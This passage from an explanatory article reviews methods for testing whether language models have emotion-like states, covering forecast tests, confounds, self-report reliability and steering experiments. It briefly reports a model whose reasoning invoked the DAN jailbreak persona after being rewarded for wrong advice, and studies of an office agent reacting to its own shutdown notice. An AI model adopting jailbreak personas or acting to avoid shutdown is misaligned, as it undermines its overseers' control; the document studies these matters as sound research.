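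The comparison answers one objection well, since a language model does not have to feel sad to be useful for research on sadness, just as a mouse does not have to hear voices. But an animal is useful only if some process at work in it is also at work in the patient. Schulz and Scheuber use the example of learned helplessness, in which a rat that could not escape earlier shocks later fails to escape shocks that it could. They reply to the analogy that the rat has never read a description of this behaviour, so an expectation about how helpless rats behave cannot be what makes it give up.

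Animal researchers also strengthen their case by checking whether treatments that help patients help the animal. With a language model, a successful treatment adds little to the evidence from the induction, because the treatment is also a text. A model that can predict how sad a person is after a bereavement can also predict how the same person feels after ten minutes of breathing exercises.

Wekenborg concedes much of this. When Nautilus asked why models reproduce human patterns, she said that a model may simply recognise the study design and want to please, and that what matters is the change in its output. That is right for some purposes. Schulz and Scheuber suggest treating such a pilot as a forecast of how patients would respond, then checking it against trials with patients. Such a forecast can be useful even if the model is in no emotion-like state. However, the analogy with animals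 requires an experiment on a treated state, which a forecast does not provide.

### Asking other models to predict the result

Researchers can estimate how much of a result extrapolation would explain by testing whether a well-read outsider could have predicted it. Schulz and Scheuber propose a forecast test, in which the outsiders are other language models that see the inducing text but take no part in the experiment. Human experts could make the forecasts instead, at greater cost. Models are reasonable substitutes, since in an earlier experiment they picked the real version of a neuroscience abstract over an altered one more often than human experts did.

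The test has six steps:

1. The researchers fix the inducing text, the readout, and how close a forecast must come to count as a match. They express this tolerance relative to the normal variation of the results.
2. They choose at least two forecasting models from developers other than the tested model's. If possible, one of them should have finished its training before the study appeared.
3. They show each forecaster the text, tell it what they will measure, and ask for two predictions under several wordings. One is for a healthy adult who has read the text, and the other is for a language model that has read it.
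4. They ask each forecaster whether it knows the study, and report the answer along with the date at which its training data end.
5. They run the experiment itself repeatedly, to see how much the results vary, and set every forecast beside the difference they observed.
6. They publish the prompts, model versions, temperatures, numbers of runs and forecasts.

The rule about developers is needed because forecasts from a copy of the tested model would be hard to interpret. A match might only mean that the same model had answered the same question twice, and a miss could simply reflect that models predict their own behaviour poorly unless trained to do so. A model from another company shares little with the tested model beyond the public literature. The forecast for a person serves a similar purpose by tying the prediction to what humans have written about humans rather than to how companies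 currently train chatbots.

Schulz and Scheuber ran the test on Ben-Zion's experiment with the original materials. Their outside forecasters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They also asked GPT-4o, but reported its forecasts separately because it comes from the same developer as GPT-4. All four models said they did not know the study. When asked what a person would score, the three outside models correctly predicted that the score would rise after the trauma stories and fall after the relaxation exercises, and by roughly how much. They did not reproduce the score for each separate combination of texts.

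The researchers then repeated the experiment on all four models, and the rise and fall appeared in every one. Two results did not match the forecasts. First, GPT-4's score had also fallen somewhat after the vacuum-cleaner manual in the original study, but this fall did not reappear in the new runs. It may have been due to chance, or it may have been specific to the version of GPT-4 that Ben-Zion and colleagues had tested, which was not among the four models. Second, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation exercises than any forecaster had predicted, and it did so again in repeated runs.

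### What a match and a miss can show

A match does not show that the tested model lacks an anxiety-like state. A model that had such a state, and whose state worked as it does in people, would give the answers that the literature describes. The match shows only that the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Bayes' rule makes the reason clear:

odds of a state after the result = odds before × P(result | state) / P(result | extrapolation)

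If an anxiety-like state and extrapolation alone would each produce the rise with probability 0.9, the fraction equals 1 and the experiment does not change the odds. Someone who already thought GPT-4 was probably anxious can still think so, but cannot cite the questionnaire as evidence.

By the same formula, a miss is weaker evidence than it may appear. Claude's unusually large fall is improbable under extrapolation, at least as the three forecasters understood it. But the fall would favour a state only if it were more probable if Claude had one, and no theory of anxiety predicts that Claude should relax more easily than a person. Forecasters can also miss because post-training has changed how the tested model talks, or because they read the prompt differently. Schulz and Scheuber therefore treat a miss as a reason to look inside the model for what produced the result, not as evidence of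 a state.

Extrapolation from human text is a more serious explanation for a language model's answers than for a person's. One could object that the test would also dismiss good experiments on people, since any psychologist can predict that people feel more anxious after hearing about an ambush, and nobody concludes that they are merely extrapolating from books. But there is independent evidence of anxiety in people, such as skin conductance, and most of it does not depend on what they have read. A language model learned to produce text by predicting human text, so its training is known to have taught it to extrapolate.

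The test is weak if the researchers set a generous tolerance, because almost any forecast then counts as a match. A forecaster may also have absorbed a study's findings from its training text even if it answers that it doesn't know the study. Schulz and Scheuber, who have tried the test on only one published result, add that it may discard real evidence of a shared process and that nobody has measured how often this happens.

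### The told copy, for states trained into the weights

A forecaster that can read a trauma story cannot read the weights of a model trained on a thousand conversations, and giving it a summary of the training would test only whether it can guess how the experiment turned out. For states that further training has put into the weights, Schulz and Scheuber propose a different comparison, the told copy. This is the model as it was before the training, with the training examples or a written account of the training kept in its context while the researchers take their measurements.

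Suppose training makes a model avoid risky options, and an untrained copy avoids them just as much after reading a description of the training. The trained model's caution may then be no more than what reading the description would produce. If the copy still takes risks after reading it, the training had an effect that the description did not.

Before drawing that second conclusion, the researchers have to check on a separate task that the copy can use such a description, since a small model may fail to follow it. Even then the comparison is imperfect, because training on material and reading it in context can affect a model differently. Schulz and Scheuber therefore consider it weaker evidence when a copy given the description does not show the change than when a forecast is wrong.

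Using a told copy also does not rule out that the training strengthened a character the model had already learned from text. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a reasoning model for giving incorrect advice, and its written reasoning began to refer more often to DAN, a persona users invented to get chatbots to ignore their safety rules. A model might similarly become more fearful by taking on the role of a fearful character. To test for this, researchers can remove the internal feature that corresponds to the character and see whether the fearful behaviour remains.

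### What the audit of 43 studies found

None of the 43 studies that Schulz and Scheuber audited had run a forecast or a told copy. They classed the induced state in 27 studies as untested against extrapolation. Extrapolation did not apply to another nine, because the machine had never learned from text or because every condition received the same input. The remaining seven induced no state. Of the 25 studies of emotion and psychopathology in language models, 16 were untested against extrapolation, three were studies to which it did not apply, and six induced no state.

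These figures describe the studies' designs, not the models. Earlier researchers could not have been expected to run a test that Schulz and Scheuber had not yet proposed. The more damaging finding is that in thirteen studies, the study's own data favoured some explanation other than a process shared with people. In twelve of those, a description, an instruction or a change in the content of the input was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect.

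The audit has limits that affect how far it can be trusted. Schulz and Scheuber knew 15 of the studies in advance, found 23 in a systematic search and four more in a later one, and added a preprint by Schulz. In that preprint, a small language model learned a new task faster if its earlier rewards had depended on its actions. Schulz and Scheuber gave the preprint no special treatment, rating its state as untested because it also had no told copy, but they judged it by rules they had written themselves.

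No human coder has checked the ratings. Claude Opus 5.5 coded every study from the full text, and GPT-6 Astra then coded all of them independently. The two models assigned the same class to 41 of the 43, including which states were untested. They agreed less often on whether a study had excluded other explanations, which takes more judgement, and the count of thirteen depends on that judgement. The finding that no study ran a forecast or a told copy is more reliable, because a reader can check it against each study's methods.

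### A forecast for the shutdown notice

In the shutdown-notice experiment, the shutdown notice raised the office agent's share of safe choices by ten percentage points. To find out whether other developers' models would have expected this, the researchers can show two of them the notices one at a time, together with the agent's two options. The models would estimate how often the reader of each notice takes the safe option.

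The tolerance depends on how much data the researchers have. With 50 completions per notice, the standard error of the difference was about 10 percentage points. If they accept any forecast within two standard errors, any prediction from a 10-point fall to a 30-point rise counts as a match, including no change. With 1,000 independent completions per notice, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points, so only predicted rises between roughly 6 and 14 points would match.

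The forecast for a person depends on what the notice would mean to them, which isn't obvious. Being shut down and replaced might correspond to losing a job or to dying, and people might gamble differently in the two cases. The researchers should try both wordings and report how much the forecasts differ. The forecast for a model is difficult for a different reason. The forecasters have read many stories in which an AI fears deletion, and the office agent was trained on such stories too. If the forecasters predict the ten-point rise for a model but not for a person, the most likely explanation is that the agent is imitating the frightened machines in those stories.

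If both forecasts match the results, the experiment provides no evidence for a fear-like state over extrapolation. If neither does, and the rise persists in repeated runs, it needs another explanation, which could still be distraction or sound reasoning about points.

The forecasts are most useful before the experiment, when the researchers can still change the design, and a few hundred calls to a model are enough to collect them. In the version where only the gamble could cancel the agent's shutdown, the hypothesis was that a frightened agent would choose the certain 5 points. Forecasters might well expect the opposite, since a character about to be destroyed usually takes its only chance of survival. The two explanations would then predict different results, so the experiment would be worth running.

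Answers on the task of labelling ambiguous messages would probably be easier to predict, because almost anyone would guess that a reader who has just learned of its own shutdown is more likely to see a threat in "Please clear the server room by Friday". Suspicion that lingers after the operator has withdrawn the notice may be harder to predict. If the forecasters expect that too, the researchers will need an induction that gives fewer clues to the answers, such as a run of failures in the agent's own work, or steering applied while every copy reads the same notice.

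## What else changed between the conditions

Even if other developers' models had failed to predict the office agent's ten-point rise in safe choices, the researchers would know only that the shutdown notice made a difference, not which part of it did. The notice threatens the agent, but it is also about AI, concerns the reader directly, and may be longer than the printer notice. Any of these last three could be a confound, a difference between the conditions that the researchers don't mean to test, which would threaten internal validity as Lin uses the term.

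### Differences in wording, settings and timing

Models can react strongly to details that most human readers would ignore. Lin describes a study by Oh and Demberg in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. Phrasing the instruction to reply in one word as a polite question also changed their judgements. If two texts in an emotion experiment differ in a dozen ways, any of them might explain the result.

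A longer notice pushes the agent's original instructions further back in the context, and models tend to give recent material more weight. It is better to write the two notices together, sentence by sentence, than to pad the shorter one, because filler adds content of its own. Recency also means that a notice just before the gamble may have more influence than one twenty messages earlier, so the notice should appear in the same place in every condition or in randomly chosen places.

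Topic and emotional vocabulary are harder to match. Ben-Zion and colleagues compared trauma stories with a text about parliaments, which differed in subject and emotional words as well as in whether anything terrible happened. Words like "screaming" make other negative words more likely later in the text, and this alone could raise an anxiety score. The best solution is to keep the words the same and change what they mean for the reader. Sofroniew and colleagues came close to this in their Tylenol test, which varied only the number of milligrams.

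A text can also act as an instruction. The agent may take the news of its shutdown as a request to leave nothing unsettled, and choose the certain 5 points to comply. The researchers can ask separate copies what a reader of the notice should do, and reword it until the answers are the same in both conditions. They should not spell out the task too explicitly, because, as Lin warns, a very explicit prompt may only measure how well the model follows instructions.

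Sampling settings can create an effect even when the texts are identical. Suppose the agent answers with a single word and chooses the safe option with probability *p* at temperature 1. At temperature *T* the probability becomes

*p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*))

An agent that takes the safe option 40% of the time at temperature 1 would take it about 31% of the time at temperature 0.5, and never at temperature zero. Researchers who ran one condition at 1 and the other at 0.5 would therefore find a difference of about nine points even if both conditions used the same notice. The fix is to use the same settings throughout and publish them.

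An unannounced update to the model is also easy to guard against. Researchers can request a dated version where the developer offers one. They can also run the conditions in random order over the same days, so that any update affects all conditions about equally.

Finally, each answer in a conversation joins the context and influences the next one, an effect called carry-over. If a model calls itself tense in its first answer, it will tend to stay consistent, so twenty answers may agree because they share a conversation and not because of any underlying state. Asking each question in a fresh context removes carry-over, but also removes any effect that needs a conversation to build up.

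### What a model infers from a single change

Even if two texts differ in only one respect, the model may infer other things from that difference. Gui and Toubia (2023) found this in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They asked GPT-4o mini, in the role of a customer, whether it would buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the regular price.

In separate prompts, researchers showed the model the same prices as in their experiment and had it fill in details that the experiment was supposed to hold constant. When the current price was higher, the model also filled in higher prices for the customer's last purchase and the competing product, and a later expiry date. These details do vary together in real shops, but the researchers had meant to change only the current price, and the model seemed to assume different shopping conditions each time they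 changed it.

The model's purchases first rose with the price and then fell, even excluding the price of zero. About 1,000 people who answered a similar survey bought less as prices rose, as economists would expect. The filled-in details make the model's pattern easier to understand, though they do not prove that the same inferences caused it.

Gui and Toubia explain the problem with two probabilities:

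P(purchase | price = *x*) and P(purchase | do(price = *x*))

A prompt about buying a product at a given price can be read as either of two questions. The first is how often people buy when they happen to find the product at that price, with everything that usually accompanies it. The second is how often they would buy if someone set that price and changed nothing else. A model trained mostly on ordinary observations may well answer the first. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes the same problem in its subtitle, "Your LLM-Simulated Experiment is an Observational Study".

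The office agent experiment has the same difficulty. The agent might infer from a shutdown notice that its work has been poor, that the company is short of money, or that the operator is watching its decisions closely. Any of these inferences could make a calm agent more cautious. Random assignment would balance such facts in an experiment on employees, because their work records exist before anyone hands them a notice. The agent has no work record beyond what its context contains, so it may infer one from the notice.

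One fix is to state the background in the prompt. Gui and Toubia tried this with Coca-Cola by stating a fixed price for the competing product. The simulated customers then bought Coke if it cost no more than the competitor and otherwise refused, a much stricter rule than real shoppers follow. Mentioning the competitor's price had made it too important. As the researchers increased the number of facts about each shopper from 14 to 30, the model's predictions improved and then got worse.

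They recommend fixing this by telling the model about the manipulation. Their revised prompt explained that the price was drawn at random and that the customer would see only one price. This made the predictions more accurate in every model they tried, by 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between the model's purchase probabilities and people's fell from 0.53 to 0.40. However, the revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting customers' behaviour, so some of the improvement may have come from that change.

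Telling the model the experimental design could harm construct validity in research on the model's own state. Gui and Toubia want accurate predictions about people, and a model that has been told the design can provide them. But if the office agent is told that researchers assigned its shutdown notice at random, it has good reason to think the threat is not real, and it may guess what the researchers hope to find. If it also takes the role of an expert, its answer becomes a prediction about how some agent would choose.

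A compromise is to put the random draw inside the story. The notice could say that the operator chose an agent by lot, which gives the reader no reason to infer that the agent's work was poor. The researchers could then use Gui and Toubia's test, asking separate copies of the model, in fresh contexts, to fill in the agent's work record and the state of the company. If the answers still differ between conditions, the notice needs further revision.

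### The identical copy and what it leaves open

In experiments on people, researchers compare groups that are similar only on average, or compare people with their own earlier behaviour. Two copies of a model differ only in what the researchers give them and in the random sampling of their replies, which researchers can average out over repeated runs.

Controls to show that the induction caused a change are already common. Schulz and Scheuber rated the 43 studies in their audit on this standard. Eleven met it in full. They compared the model with an identical copy, tested what it could do or tended to do, and recorded how long the change lasted. Another 25 met it in part, most of them falling short because they recorded only a questionnaire score or some other output. Seven did not meet it.

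Comparing identical copies of a model shows whether the input affected behaviour, but not which feature of the input did. If one copy reads a soldier's 300-word first-person account of an ambush and the other reads nothing, a difference in their behaviour could come from the ambush, the first-person voice or the presence of any text at all. To isolate one of these features, researchers need a matched control, a copy that receives the same input with only that feature removed.

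Researchers also need to know whether the change persists in a new context. Schulz and Scheuber call a state "lasting" if it does and "in-context" if it does not. GPT-4's anxiety scores in the study by Ben-Zion and colleagues were in-context, because the study did not change the model's weights. The relaxation exercises could lower the next score, but their effect could not have carried over to a new context.

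An in-context state can still be real. Schulz and Scheuber compare it to the psychosis that high doses of amphetamine can cause, which doctors recognise as psychosis even though it passes within days of stopping the drug. But claims that trauma persists, or that a treatment works permanently, require a lasting state. They also require a different control. Any further training may change a model, so the right comparison is a copy trained for the same number of steps on neutral material.

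### Chatbots as therapy clients

*When AI Takes the Couch*, a University of Luxembourg study (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2025; preprint revised July 2026), used several of these controls. The researchers told versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that they were therapy clients and asked about their early years, relationships and failures. The models responded with life stories about their training. Gemini compared the people who had corrected its answers to strict parents, and Grok spoke of "invisible walls". Claude repeatedly declined the role.

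The researchers ran 525 sessions in which they varied the conditions and counted recurring themes, such as shame, punishment and fear of replacement. In 200 of these sessions, they tested carry-over by asking the questions either in one continuous conversation or each in a fresh context. Resetting the history made little difference overall (0.13 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.15 to 0.41). The first answer contained 2.33 themes on average in both conditions, so carry-over did not create the themes. It did strengthen them, because the number then rose from question to question in the continuous conversations and fell in the fresh ones.

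In another condition, Khadangi and colleagues banned all talk of training, datasets and developers. The share of answers containing explicit training terms fell from 17.1% to 1.1%, and the total number of themes fell by about one standard deviation. Answers expressing shame stayed about as common (42.3% without the ban and 44.0% with it). The models still described their training in other words, and the researchers concluded that the content did not depend on the vocabulary. But they had told the models to put related ideas into everyday language, so the models were partly following instructions when they paraphrased. The persistence of shame is better evidence, although questions about failure and self-worth encourage answers expressing shame with or without the ban.

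Changing the interviewer's manner produced the most striking result. Another 100 sessions each ended with the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety scale from 0 to 21, on which a person who scores 10 or more has at least moderate anxiety. The average score was 13.1 after a warm interviewer and 0.04 after a neutral one. It was 14.0 after an interviewer who reframed each answer in the style of cognitive therapy, and zero after one who declined to engage with feelings. The models recognised the questionnaire in every session, so recognition alone cannot explain the difference.

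Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema", by which they mean a pattern in the output and not suffering. The resets support a stable tendency to bring up certain themes when someone asks a model about itself. But the anxiety scores fell from moderate to almost nothing when the interviewer stopped being warm, even though the weights and the seven questions stayed the same. The scores are therefore poor evidence that the interview uncovered a lasting anxiety.

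Even the effect of warmth is uncertain. By the time the model received the questionnaire, the warm conversations already contained many of its own emotional answers, so the interviewer's manner may have affected the results mainly through carry-over from those answers. In the 200-session experiment, the warmer interviewer also drew out slightly fewer themes. A cleaner test would put the same transcript before every questionnaire and vary only the interviewer's final remarks.

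### Inducing a state through outcomes

Induction by consequences avoids describing the danger, but it has confounds of its own.

The classic example is the experiment that led to the idea of learned helplessness. Pairs of dogs received electric shocks. One dog in each pair could end a shock by pressing a panel. Its partner received shocks of the same number and length, but its panel did nothing. Most of the partners later failed to escape new shocks by jumping over a low barrier. Because both dogs in a pair had received the same shocks, the experimenters attributed the difference in their later behaviour to control over the shocks. One dog may suffer more than another from the same shock, but this objection doesn't apply to identical copies of a model.

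*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) adapted the design to small Qwen3 models. The models played a game in which they answered A or B twice, and the rewards adjusted their weights. In each pair of copies, one usually earned a reward for answering B and then A. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Schulz then kept only the weights and trained both copies on a new task. The copy whose answers had affected its rewards learned faster in all eight pairs.

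Equal rewards did not isolate the effect of control, because the two groups had practised different answers. The copies with control had given the rewarded answer in 4,039 of their 4,096 games, and their twins in 634. When Schulz trained further copies on the first group's answers without the game's rewards, those copies gained most of the same advantage.

A second experiment removed this confound by fixing the answers in advance. Both copies trained on identical answers in the same order, and each received exactly two rewards in every batch of eight games. The first copy's rewards always followed the answer "B, then A", while the second copy's fell on games chosen without regard to the answers. The first copy, the one with control, again learned a new task faster, this time in all 16 pairs. Over the first eight training steps, its probability of giving the correct answer rose by 8.67 percentage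 points more than the other copy's.

The remaining difference is that the rewards pushed the copy with control towards the same answer in every batch, but pushed its twin in changing directions. Schulz leaves open whether the advantage comes from control or just from consistent training. The result is also not evidence of helplessness. In the first experiment, copies without control learned about as fast as copies that had received no reward training, so lacking control had done them little harm. The study does offer emotion research a way to produce a lasting change without any text that names a state.

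The slot-machine study from the audit is closer to ordinary use, because the outcomes reach the model through its context. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 and a machine that returned an average of 90 cents per dollar bet. With bets fixed at $10, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games. When they could choose any bet from $5 to $100, the range was 5% to 72%.

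Models that choose their bets can also bet more, so the researchers ran a version in which the fixed bet equalled the most that the other group could stake. Three models still went bankrupt more often when they could choose, by 7 to 45 percentage points. With Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers added one freedom at a time. The bankruptcy rate was 2% with a fixed stake of $70, 5% when the model chose its stake once, and 85% when it could choose again after every round. This suggests that the decision after a loss matters. But a player who loses the first $70 can't cover another $70 stake, so the fixed game left little opportunity to chase losses.

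Half of the prompt versions included a hint about hidden patterns, and Schulz and Scheuber note that the reasoning scored as an illusion of control was most prominent in those versions. This is a serious problem for claims about what the models believed. It is less serious for the effect of choosing the bet, because the main experiment included the hint equally often with fixed and chosen bets. The hint might still have had more influence on models that could act on it by choosing their bets, so the cleanest comparison uses only the games without it. The three-model test with equal maximum bets cannot provide that comparison, because Lee and colleagues left the hint in every prompt.

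Two copies of the office agent could do the same tasks with a tool that fails equally often for both. One copy could fix each fault by trying again. The other copy's faults would last as long as the first's, whatever it tried. If the copy without control then chose the safe option more often, neither the number of failures nor any mention of danger could explain the difference. The log of failed attempts would still be text in its context, so the result would also need a forecast test.

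### The shutdown notice as a factorial experiment

The original experiment compared a notice about the agent's shutdown with one about a printer's, which changed both the topic and the system affected. A factorial design tests every combination of two features, here whether the notice contains a threat and whether it concerns the agent or another system.

Suppose the office has two agents, number 4 and number 7. Each agent's instructions give its number, and each is the reader in half of the runs. One notice reads, "The operator drew agent 4 by lot for permanent shutdown at nine tonight." The harmless version replaces "permanent shutdown" with "routine inspection", and both versions also exist for agent 7. All four notices have 13 words. The same shutdown notice applies to the reader in one run and to a colleague in another, so its wording cannot explain a difference between those runs.

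One sentence may still have quirks, so the researchers would write perhaps twenty paraphrases, keep the four versions of each at equal length, and check that the result does not depend on a few of them. They would use one dated model version and one temperature, run the conditions in random order, and start every run in a fresh context. With these invented results, they could separate the effects:

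| Share of safe choices | Notice concerns the reader | Notice concerns the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent shutdown | 50% | 46% |
| Routine inspection | 41% | 40% |

The threat raises safe choices by 9 points when it concerns the reader and by 6 points when it concerns the other agent. The part that depends on the reader's own shutdown is the difference between these effects:

(50 − 41) − (46 − 40) = 3 points

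Two thirds of the apparent fear would therefore be a response to reading about any agent's shutdown. The remaining 3 points would be hard to detect, because even with 1,000 independent completions in each of the four conditions, the standard error would be about 3.1 points.

If a larger study confirmed the difference, it would show that the agent's behaviour depends on whose shutdown the notice announced. Sound reasoning about the points could still explain the difference, so the researchers would also run the same four conditions with the task of labelling ambiguous messages.

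## What self-reports and scored answers measure

The factorial version of the shutdown-notice experiment isolates the effect of the agent's own shutdown, but it still measures it with a single gamble. Many published studies rely on weaker measures, such as a model's rating of its own state or another model's rating of its reply. To interpret a difference in any of these measures, researchers need to know how consistent the measure is and what else can affect it.

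### Reliability and the limit it sets

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results while the thing it measures stays the same. Psychologists check this by repeating the test, giving an equivalent version in different words, and checking whether the items within a test agree. A reliability coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than error. According to Lin, 0.70 to 0.90 is a common benchmark for tests on people, and one well-validated personality inventory reaches 0.76 to 0.84 when people retake it over eight weeks.

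Error in either of two measures weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If an anxiety questionnaire has a reliability of 0.40, its observed correlation with a perfectly measured outcome can be at most √0.40, or about 0.63, because the true correlation cannot exceed 1. If the outcome has a reliability of 0.70, the limit falls to about 0.53. Unreliable measures of fear may thus correlate only weakly even if a fear-like state drives them all. These limits assume that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Carry-over between questions in the same conversation breaks that assumption and can make the correlation look stronger than it is.

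Setting the temperature to zero makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, but it doesn't remove bias from the wording of a question. If one wording happens to favour "very much so", the model will keep giving that answer. Temperature zero also distorts the size of effects. Suppose an office agent has a 40% chance of playing safe after one notice and a 49% chance after another. At temperature zero it would gamble every time after both, while a change from 49% to 51% would look like a complete reversal.

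Lin cites *Is Machine Psychology Here?* (Löhn et al., 2024) for the further objection that the setting with the most consistent answers may be the least typical of ordinary use. Lin also compares such a measure to a clinical thermometer in boiling water. The thermometer gives the same reading each time because it stops at the top of its scale, so the reading doesn't show how hot the water is.

Answering consistently across equivalent wordings is a harder test, and models often fail it. Their personality profiles change depending on whether the options are labelled with letters or numbers, and whether the scale runs forwards or backwards. In Oh and Demberg's study of moral judgements, such details could make models change their answers more than 70% of the time. Coda-Forno and colleagues averaged over option orders, which works if the biases cancel out, but a study that uses only one order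 cannot show whether they would.

A model can also contradict itself within a questionnaire. Lin reports that models have endorsed both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert", which reflects a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content. Suppose a 20-item anxiety scale with answers from 1 to 4 has ten items about tension and ten about calm, with the calm items scored in reverse. A model that answers "very much so" to every item scores 10 × 4 + 10 × 1 = 50, which clinicians would read as high anxiety on the scale that Ben-Zion and colleagues used. A model that answers "not at all" to every item also scores 50, even though it has denied feeling tense. Researchers can detect both patterns by reporting the tension and calm scores separately.

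Models sometimes give coherent answers to well-known questionnaires, but Lin notes that the coherence can disappear when the phrasing is unfamiliar, so good agreement among items is not always reassuring. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that when psychologists use a test on a new group of people, they check whether the scores still mean the same thing. Researchers can't assume this property, called measurement invariance, when the new group consists of language models.

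Even consistent self-descriptions may not predict behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) takes its title from this mismatch. Lin gives the example of a model that scores low on extraversion but writes highly extraverted responses to open-ended scenarios. Indirect measures have sometimes done better. In one study, researchers estimated a model's general tone from its associations with 5,000 neutral words, and the estimate correlated above 0.85 with the tone of the text the model wrote. This prediction is useful, but both measures concern the model's choice of words, so it is not much evidence of an emotion-like state.

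### Trained ways of talking about feelings

Questions about emotion raise a further problem because developers train assistants in how to talk about themselves. Many assistants have learned to reply that, as an AI, they do not have feelings. A low score may reflect this training, in which case it would be equally low whatever state the model was in. Training can also raise scores. Human raters tend to prefer agreeable replies, so post-training that rewards their preferences can make a model accept the assumption in a question such as "How anxious has this conversation made you?"

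A model that denies every feeling appears anxious on the balanced scale above but scores zero on the GAD-7, where all seven items describe symptoms. The models that Khadangi and colleagues interviewed as therapy clients averaged 0.04 on the GAD-7 after speaking with a neutral interviewer. That interview may have induced nothing, or the models may have gone back to denying feelings.

Scoring refusals as zero can distort a model's average score. Suppose a model averages 10 points on a distress scale whenever it answers. If a notice makes it refuse 30% of the time, its average falls to 7, and the notice seems to have calmed it. Excluding refusals is not much safer, because the remaining runs may differ between conditions. The best solution is to report the refusal rate separately.

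### Asking can change the answer

Psychologists have found that people's bodies react differently to an emotional situation when someone asks them how they feel. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) looked for a similar effect in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user. The study tracked wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity.

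The researchers tracked these states with probes, which are simple calculations that read a property from a model's internal activity. To build the wellbeing probe, they told the model to act happy in some replies and sad in others, and took the difference in average activity between the two sets of replies as a direction. The probe measures how far the activity at a given moment lies along that direction. After each turn, the researchers also asked the model to rate itself, for example by scoring its happiness from 0 to 9. They left the question and answer out of the continuing conversation so that the ratings could not affect later turns.

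The rating question shifted the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in the conversation without the question. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as far, so the shift does not depend on asking about feelings. In the cases with a reliable positive association, probe readings taken before the rating question explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings, while readings taken afterwards explained 13.6%. Over the ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe readings for all three fell.

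The ratings were not very specific either. The rating for a state was linked most closely to the probe for that state in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state. A model's self-ratings were also related almost as closely to its ratings of the user as to its ratings of "the assistant" in the third person. In larger models, the self-ratings differed more from the ratings of the user, and asking the question changed the probe readings slightly less. But the self-ratings did not follow the activity before the question any more closely, and they were no more specific to the state being rated.

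The large shift may have occurred because the probes were measuring momentary activity all along, rather than a lasting state that the question disturbed. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotional activity in Claude follows whatever matters for the next stretch of text, and a question about length changes what the model is about to write. Even so, a rating that hardly tracks the activity before the question is a poor measure of how earlier text affected the model. The result comes from compressed versions of fairly small models, which answered one wording of each question without reasoning first.

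Martorell and Bianchi also steered the models along the probe directions while asking for ratings, which changed the average rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state. The ratings therefore depend on internal activity. But a model steered towards happiness might rate anyone as happier, so a change in its self-rating does not show that it is reporting on its own state.

### A test of whether models notice an added state

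Researchers can use steering to check a model's self-report against something they know about its internal activity. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) used directions for pain, sadness and fear from an earlier study, in which adding the pain direction changed which buttons models pressed. The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Ferrara also tested the Qwen model with an adapter, a small set of additional weights trained to stop it from denying feelings.

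Ferrara added one of the directions to each model's activity while it read and answered 120 neutral tasks. The added vector was 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 or 1.5 times the typical length of the activity vector. In a new turn, Ferrara asked whether anything had changed and had the model choose between pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing. Ferrara worded the question in three ways, calling it a research check, asking about an injected pattern, or just asking how the model felt.

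Ferrara used three controls. In sham runs, the model went through the whole procedure with no added vector, which measured how often it reported a change when there was none. Other runs added random directions, scaled to disrupt the model's choice of words as much as the pain direction did. If the model reported pain in these runs too, it might only have detected that something was wrong. In the text-only condition, the model was given its own altered answer with no vector added, so any emotion it named must have come from the words.

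The models almost never reported the added pain. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model, wording and strength, they never named it. In the other, Llama at the highest strength named pain in 4 of 120 trials, and in 3 of the same 120 from the text alone. Across all three emotions, 106 of the 108 combinations had no trial in which the model named the right emotion with the state present but not from the text alone. The other two had one such trial each.

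Ferrara repeated the test on the larger Qwen2.5-32B, with and without its own adapter. The model did not name the added pain in any of 2,880 trials. In all 17,640 reports it gave without the adapter, it said that nothing had changed.

The models still contained this information when they answered. A probe of their activity just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. When the models had only the altered text, the same method reached 58% to 77%. The probe shows that an outside observer could recover the state, but not that the model was using that information.

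Ferrara tested whether a correct report was possible by training another adapter on 80 of the tasks, using transcripts whose text was the same in every condition. On the remaining 40 tasks, the models with this adapter named the state correctly every time, while the untrained models never named pain, sadness or fear. But the training may have created this ability. After Ferrara trained Qwen on six directions, Qwen named five new ones correctly in at most 6% of trials under the wording used in training, and reported sadness as pain every time.

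Trained denial does not explain the lack of emotion reports. After an adapter removed the denial, the smaller Qwen model answered "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials when asked about an injected pattern. It gave the same answer in the sham runs, so the adapter had replaced one habitual answer with another.

"Pain" may be the wrong label for the pain direction. In a check on Llama, Ferrara added this direction while the model completed sentences ending in "I feel". The model never wrote words such as "hurt" or "ache", but at strength 0.6, nine of ten completions contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless". The five answers offered in the main test did not include worthlessness, so the model may have lacked a suitable option. The missing option would not explain why the unmodified models nearly always chose "nothing".

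### The exceptions for fear and sadness

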